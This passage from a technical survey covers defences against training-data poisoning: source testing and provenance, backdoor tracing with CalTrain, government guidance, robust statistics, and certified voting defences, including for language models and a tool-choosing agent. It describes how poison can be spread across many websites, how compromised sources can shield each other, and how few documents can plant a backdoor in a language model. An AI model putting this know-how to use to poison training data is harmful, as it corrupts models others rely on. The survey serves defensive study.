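Baracaldo and colleagues simulated devices that each contributed the same number of examples. Compromised devices sent only poisoned data, and honest ones sent only clean data. With ten honest devices, two compromised ones and artificial data in two classes, the attack lowered accuracy by 20% on average. The defense needed at least 120 trusted examples to help. With 280, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on clean data.

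The table shows average accuracy when each device contributed 50 examples. The fourth column gives results for an improved version of the test by Nelson and colleagues. A model that guessed would score 50%.

| Devices compromised | Clean data only | No defence | Testing each example | Testing each device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 86% | 89% | 83% |
| 20% | 93% | 62% | 66% | 73% |
| 30% | 93% | 50% | 51% | 73% |
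| 40% | 93% | 50% | 50% | 74% |
| 50% | 92% | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| 60% | 92% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| 70% | 91% | 50% | 50% | 56% |

Grouping helped most when the attack was severe. When only a tenth of the devices were compromised, the model was less accurate with grouping than with no defence. Discarding an honest device by mistake removes 50 good examples, compared with one when a single honest example is discarded.

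A year later, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, adapted the method for networks of connected sensors and added a step to reduce such mistakes. They measured how much accuracy changed when they removed honest groups, and discarded a suspect group only if its removal raised accuracy by more than the average of those changes plus one standard deviation. With 300 trusted examples, the method improved the model even when seven of the ten devices were compromised. The 2017 version had stopped helping at five in a similar test with 100 examples per device. The new threshold is still fairly loose, because it would flag about one honest group in six if the changes follow a bell curve.

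### Results without trusted test data

A developer with no trusted examples has to test models on data that may contain poison. The 2017 and 2018 papers both describe a version of the method for this case, in which the developer sets aside part of every source's data for evaluation. When testing a source, the developer removes its data from both the training and evaluation sets, so that the source cannot influence its own test.

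In a small simulation, the correct boundary between two classes was 0, but 30 falsely labelled points from a compromised source moved the learned boundary to 2.84. When Baracaldo and colleagues removed that source from the training data only, the boundary moved back to −0.20, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%. The evaluation set still contained the source's false labels, so correct predictions on those points counted as errors. When the researchers removed those points too, accuracy rose to 93%.

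They tested this version on pictures of the digits 4 and 0, using the optimised poison of Biggio and colleagues. This version improved the classifier when less than 25% of the data was poisoned, but not at 25% or above. The tests were small, with about 120 training pictures and five runs.

Two compromised sources can also protect each other. In another simulation, one source moved the boundary while the other placed falsely labelled points between the correct boundary and the new one. Removing the first source then lowered measured accuracy from 89% to 78%, so that source passed the test. An attacker can use a similar method to make an honest source look compromised.

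Baracaldo and colleagues reply that the second source's points still look like ordinary poison, so the method can catch that source. The developer should then retest the others. With 1,000 sources, repeated checks could require up to about a million comparisons instead of 1,000, although testing the most suspicious sources first would reduce that number.

### Tracing a backdoor to its contributor

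Source testing works best against availability attacks because it detects poisoning by a change in accuracy. A developer who suspects a particular error can measure that error instead. But poisoned data that plants a backdoor does not lower accuracy on test data without the trigger, so its source would probably pass the test.

*Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that uses provenance after an attack has succeeded. CalTrain lets several organisations train a model together without showing one another their data. Each organisation encrypts its data, and a protected part of the server's processor decrypts it and discards anything that fails authentication. After training, CalTrain uses the finished model to compute a fingerprint of every training example and links each fingerprint to whoever contributed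 the example. If a user notices a wrong prediction, an investigator can search these records for the examples that caused it.

The researchers tested the method on a published backdoor attack and identified the poisoned and mislabelled examples and the participants who had supplied them. The method depends on someone noticing a wrong prediction and on contributors agreeing to hand over the original examples for inspection.

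### Signed poison and unsigned web pages

The most basic objection to provenance is that a signature shows who vouched for data, not whether the data is true. Even accurate data can poison a model. In an example from the 2018 paper, a regulator places sensors around factories to learn how their emissions affect air quality. To keep the model from associating a harmful chemical with pollution, a factory manager releases it beside a sensor when the air is likely to be very good, and the sensor signs an accurate reading.

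The signature is still useful here because the manager cannot make the reading appear to come from another factory. All the manager's poisoned readings therefore end up in a few groups that the regulator can test. Signatures also let a developer remove everything from a supplier who turns out to be dishonest, though a model may have trained on that data by then.

Much web data is unsigned. A collector can sign its own copy of a page, but this only protects against later changes. Less formal records may be enough to find bad sources. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest grouping tweets by account, because the record of which account posted a tweet is generally accurate even if an attacker has broken into the account. A collector could similarly group web pages by domain. Because domains change hands, the collector would also need to record the date of each copy and treat a domain before and after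 a sale as two sources.

Grouping by domain causes another problem when a page contains both the owner's article and strangers' comments. The developer may discard an honest blog because its comments are harmful, or keep poisoned comments because the articles are useful enough to outweigh the harm. The developer could avoid this by separating the comments when extracting the text and grouping them by account where the site shows account names, although an attacker can open many accounts.

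### Poison spread over many sources

Poison spread across many sources is harder to counter. If an attacker puts one poisoned document on each of 250 websites, removing one website leaves 249 documents, which would probably work about as well. Comparing results with and without any one website therefore wouldn't reveal the attack. Testing every website separately would also cost far too much for a large language model, whose training data may come from millions of sites.

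For datasets with many sources, Baracaldo and colleagues propose training small models on 10 to 20 randomly chosen groups, with and without the group under test. This gives each group more influence on the model and takes less computation, but the effect of one poisoned document may still be too small to notice. A developer can also group sources by something they share, such as a software version or location. A shared purchase date might link 250 domains bought by one attacker, but comments posted by an attacker on thousands of unrelated blogs might have only their wording in common, so the developer would again have to rely on content-based filters.

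### Official guidance

The *AI Data Security* guidance that IC3 published in May 2025 covers provenance in some detail. Its ten recommended practices begin with using reliable sources and tracking where data came from. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

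Much of the advice resembles VAMP. The advice is to use a signed database that records every change in an append-only ledger, so nobody can secretly rewrite the history. The original publisher should sign the data, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision, using signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. A developer who permanently crops or resizes a picture should store the result as a new entry. Before each training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate, and stop and audit the data if the check fails.

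The guidance also advises buyers to consider requiring a certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromised data, a supplier who never looked for poison could honestly sign it. It would be stronger evidence if suppliers also provided test results for their filters, which IC3 describes as the ideal.

IC3 tells operators that gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This advice could mislead people who run continually retrained detectors. In the Boiling Frog attack on traffic detectors, the attacker succeeded by slowly increasing the amount of extra traffic.

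NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025) gives provenance a smaller role. NIST suggests that developers clean a dataset before protecting it with provenance and integrity records. The order matters because signing an uncleaned dataset preserves any poison in it. NIST calls targeted attacks notoriously hard to defend against, and lists provenance alongside access controls and sanitization as defences. As an additional layer of defence, it recommends tracing a discovered attack back to the responsible training data, which CalTrain does.

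In March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) expanded its advice on AI supply chains together with the NSA and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the guidance treats training data as one of six parts of the supply chain, along with models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. It is meant to help organisations that buy AI systems decide what to ask of vendors.

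On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new taxonomy that focuses on attacks on AI agents. The public can comment on it until 18 December, so the 2025 edition remains the latest final version.

### How widely developers use provenance

There is little evidence of how many developers sign training data or check signatures. In 2021, Stokes and colleagues wrote that people passed on datasets and trained models with little or no authentication, but this was their general impression, not a survey finding.

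Most of the later evidence is about hashes, which few collectors check even though they are easier to adopt than signed manifests. Until "some sort of trust infrastructure" exists, IC3 advises organisations against using crawled pages they cannot check. This implies that the agencies knew of no adequate system in May 2025.

The summaries that European law requires are a limited form of provenance, since they list sources but not individual documents. Developers may keep much more detailed records internally.

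## Training methods that tolerate undetected poison

Filters and provenance records miss some poison, so a developer can assume that some remains in the training set and choose a training method that limits its effect. Some methods limit the rise in a model's average error. Others, called certified defences, provide a proof that poison below a stated amount cannot change a given prediction.

### Robust estimation

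The median is the simplest robust estimate, since a few false temperature readings hardly move it, however extreme they are. Another is the trimmed mean, for which the developer discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. This works if the attacker controls a smaller share of the values than the developer discards at each end.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) considers an attacker who inspects all the clean data and then replaces a fraction *ε* of it, where *ε* is less than half. More data cannot remove the error this causes. If the clean values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, no method can guarantee an error much below *ε*. If the developer knows only that the variance is at most 1, the limit rises to about √*ε*, because a few extreme values might be genuine. With 1% contamination,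 the two limits are roughly 0.01 and 0.1.

Simple medians work badly when each example consists of thousands of numbers, as is often the case in machine learning. Taking the median of each number separately leaves a small error in each one, and in *d* dimensions these errors can add up to about *ε*√*d* standard deviations, where *ε* is the fraction of contaminated examples. With 10,000 dimensions and 1% contamination, the total can reach about one standard deviation.

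Discarding distant examples doesn't solve the problem. In 10,000 dimensions, an ordinary example lies about 100 standard deviations from the centre, because small deviations in each dimension add up. An attacker can therefore place 1% of the data 100 standard deviations away in a single direction. These poisoned examples are about as far out as ordinary ones, but together they move the average by one standard deviation.

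According to Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, every method known before 2016 either took impossibly long in high dimensions or had an error that grew with the number of dimensions. Two research groups, one of which included Kamath, then found practical alternatives. One of them repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the average and find the direction in which the data varies most.
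2. If the variance in that direction is about what clean data would have, stop and use the average.
3. Otherwise, find a distance along that direction beyond which there are far more examples than clean data would produce.
4. Remove those examples and start again.

In the example above, the poison adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 100², or 99, to a variance that should be 1, so it stands out. To avoid detection, the attacker has to move the poison to within about two units of the centre, where 1% of the data can shift the average by only about 0.02. The spectral signatures backdoor filter also looks for the direction of greatest variance, but this method has the advantage of a proof that once the variance looks normal, any remaining poison has little effect on the average. The proof assumes that the clean data follows a bell curve of known shape and that the contaminated share is below a fixed limit.

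The first versions needed too much data and computing time for many uses. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) reduced both. *Sever* (2018) then applied the idea to training by filtering each example's gradient. On the Enron spam dataset with 1% outliers, its error rate was 7.3%, compared with 13.4–20.5% for simpler outlier filters and 3% when the data had no outliers.

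ANTIDOTE, the network traffic anomaly detector based on median deviations, belongs to the same family. These methods protect average performance, so they offer little assurance against attacks that target a single photograph or use a rare trigger.

### A limit on average loss

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated the most damage any attack could do when a developer filters the data and then trains a simple classifier. Their bound covers the classifier's average loss and does not guarantee any particular prediction.

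Their argument relies on the fact that training chooses the parameters with the lowest total loss. For any parameters *θ*, the attacker can do no worse than put all the poison where *θ* has the highest loss that the filter allows. The loss after poisoning is therefore at most

average loss of *θ* on the clean data + *ε* × highest loss of *θ* on any example that passes the filter

where *ε* is the amount of poison divided by the amount of clean data. The trained model has the lowest total loss of all, so this limit applies to it whichever *θ* the researchers use. They search for the *θ* that gives the lowest limit. The search also produces a set of poisoned examples, which shows how close a real attack can come.

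The result relies on the approximations that the model's loss on test data is close to its loss on clean training data and that the filter removes no clean examples that matter much. It also requires a convex loss, meaning that training can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest, so it doesn't apply to deep networks.

The researchers first gave the filter the true centre of each class, which a real developer would not know. They tested it on pictures of the digits 1 and 7 and of dogs and fish. Even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, and the proven limits were 7% and 10%. Film reviews were much easier to attack because they contained many irrelevant words that an attacker could use without making the poison look unusual. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%.

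The filter was much weaker when it had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, because the attacker could then shift the centres, and the filter with them. With 30% poison, the error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and to 22% on the dogs and fish. Both datasets were still provably resistant to poison of up to 5%.

A developer needs clean data to calculate the limit, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend the limit as a way to compare defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a system in use.

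### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a certified defence that works with deep networks and needs no clean data. The developer

1. assigns each example to one of *k* parts by a fixed rule,
2. trains a separate model on each part, and
3. has all the models classify each new input and uses the most common answer.

The rule that assigns an example to a part must depend only on that example. Levine and Feizi add up a picture's pixel values, divide by *k*, the number of parts, and use the remainder to choose the part. If they had assigned pictures by position in the file, one inserted picture could have moved all the later ones into different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so that a part with the same contents always produces the same model.

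Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, with 35 for "dog" and 15 for "parrot". An added example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. The proof assumes the worst, which is that a single poisoned example is enough to switch that model from "dog" to "parrot". Each switch narrows the gap of 20 votes by two, so ten switches produce a 25–25 tie. The software settles ties in favour of the class with the lower number. If that is "dog", the answer survives ten poisoned examples. If it is "parrot", ten would change the answer, so the guarantee covers only nine. In general, the vote tolerates

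(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − *t*) / 2, rounded down

changes, where *t* is 1 if the runner-up has the lower number and 0 otherwise. Deleting an example counts as one change. Altering one counts as two, because the new version may belong in a different part.

The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like. It also covers data that is already poisoned. If the data contains up to ten poisoned additions, the developer knows that training on the clean data would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, since the proof shows only that the poison didn't change it.

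### The cost in accuracy

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on three standard image datasets. The last column is the number of additions or deletions at which the system is still guaranteed to classify half of the test pictures correctly.

| Dataset | Training pictures | Parts | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
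| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

An ordinary network trained on all of CIFAR-10 easily exceeds 90% accuracy, so the developer gives up more than 20 percentage points for protection against nine changes, or 0.018% of the training pictures. Splitting the data into more parts raises the highest possible guarantee, which is half the number of parts, but each model then learns from fewer pictures and the models disagree more. Accuracy drops least on digits because a network can learn them from a few dozen examples.

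The loss of accuracy is larger on harder tasks. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained models on 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 52.53% with one model to 35.92% with three parts and 18.29% with 16. Training took 2.9 hours instead of the single model's 5.3, because they used narrower networks for the parts. Classifying the 50,000 test pictures took up to eight times as long.

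This limitation may be partly unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes *n* clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*. If this is true, voting among models that learn from as few examples as possible comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

Voting can also protect against far more poison than its guarantee covers. Wang and Feizi planted a one-pixel trigger in 1,281 pictures. Splitting the data among 16 models cut the attack success rate from 67% to 0.35%, although the proof covers at most eight changes. Each model saw only about 80 of the poisoned pictures, too few to learn such a faint trigger. When the trigger was a large black square, 80 pictures were enough, and the attack still worked 99% of the time.

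### Stronger certificates

In *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023), the models vote twice. The second vote is between the two leading classes, so models that first chose another class also help decide the result. With the training data split into 50 parts and up to 20 changes made to it, the share of CIFAR-10 pictures guaranteed to be classified correctly rose from 19.93% under the previous best method to 47.61%.

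Most of that gain came from training 32 networks on each part and averaging their scores. The second vote added at most 3.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10. The 47.61% figure also needs some caution, because the same method reached only 27.47% with 16 networks per part, while on road signs going from 16 to 32 made almost no difference.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) makes progress on a narrower attack, in which the attacker can change only labels. It calculates how many changed labels it takes to switch a model's vote, instead of assuming that one is always enough. With this method, a system with ten parts tolerated a median of 219 changed labels on CIFAR-10, compared with 173 for the same kind of model with 1,000 parts. Both figures are below the 392 that Levine and Feizi reported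 for label changes in 2020, so the main advance is needing far fewer models. A single model trained on all the data did better still, with guarantees for some pictures at up to 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set. These calculations are exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real ones.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives robustness guarantees from training with added random noise, which limits the influence of any one example. The guarantees can also cover an attacker who changes both the training data and the test input, as in a backdoor attack.

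Splitting the training data reduces accuracy especially when labels are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies models that classify items in a network of links. Their accuracy fell to just over 20% when the training data was split into 100 parts, and letting them also learn from unlabelled items restored it to about 70–80%. But when the attacker could change both labels and links, the method gave hardly any useful guarantee against even one change.

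### Why language models are harder to certify

A language model needs far more data than a digit classifier. By the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, the data for one model with 13 billion parameters, split 500 ways, would be enough for models with only 26 million parameters each. The developer could train larger models, but each would still get only a five-hundredth of the text, and the developer would have to run all 500 to answer a question. If a fact appears in only one document, 499 models never train on it and will probably outvote the one that does.

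The number of parts also limits the guarantee. With 500 parts, even a unanimous vote tolerates at most 250 poisoned documents, the number Souly and colleagues used to plant a gibberish backdoor in a single model. If the rule assigns documents to parts at random, about 350 poisoned documents are enough to reach half of the parts. One poisoned document would rarely corrupt the model trained on its part, so the vote might well survive, but its survival isn't guaranteed.

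Voting is also difficult with open-ended answers, because 500 models could answer a question correctly in 500 different wordings, and each wording would get one vote. The developer can have the models vote on each token instead, but one changed token can alter everything that follows.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees. Stability means that poison cannot change the answer. Validity means that it cannot produce a particular harmful answer. Validity is easier to guarantee and is often all that matters. Suppose 20 models split 12 to 8 between two harmless words. Two or three poisoned examples could change the winner. Making a harmful word with no votes win would take seven or eight, because the attacker would have to draw votes from both harmless words.

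One test of validity used an agent that chooses which software tool to use. The 50,000 training examples were split into 500 parts, and a copy of a model with 1 billion parameters was fine-tuned on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but require much more hardware. A version that adjusted only the last three layers was about six times faster, but its accuracy was 54%, and in the median case an attacker would have to poison at least 163 examples.

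Guarantees for ordinary chat were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences between answers into 20 parts and trained three small chatbots. With one poisoned example, the guaranteed part of an answer averaged about six tokens under a simple vote and eight with a run-off. With nine poisoned examples, the guaranteed part was about one token or less. But when an actual attack altered 10% of the preference data, voting reduced its highest success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

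None of these guarantees covers pretraining. All 500 copies of the tool-using agent started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor already in that model could affect every vote.
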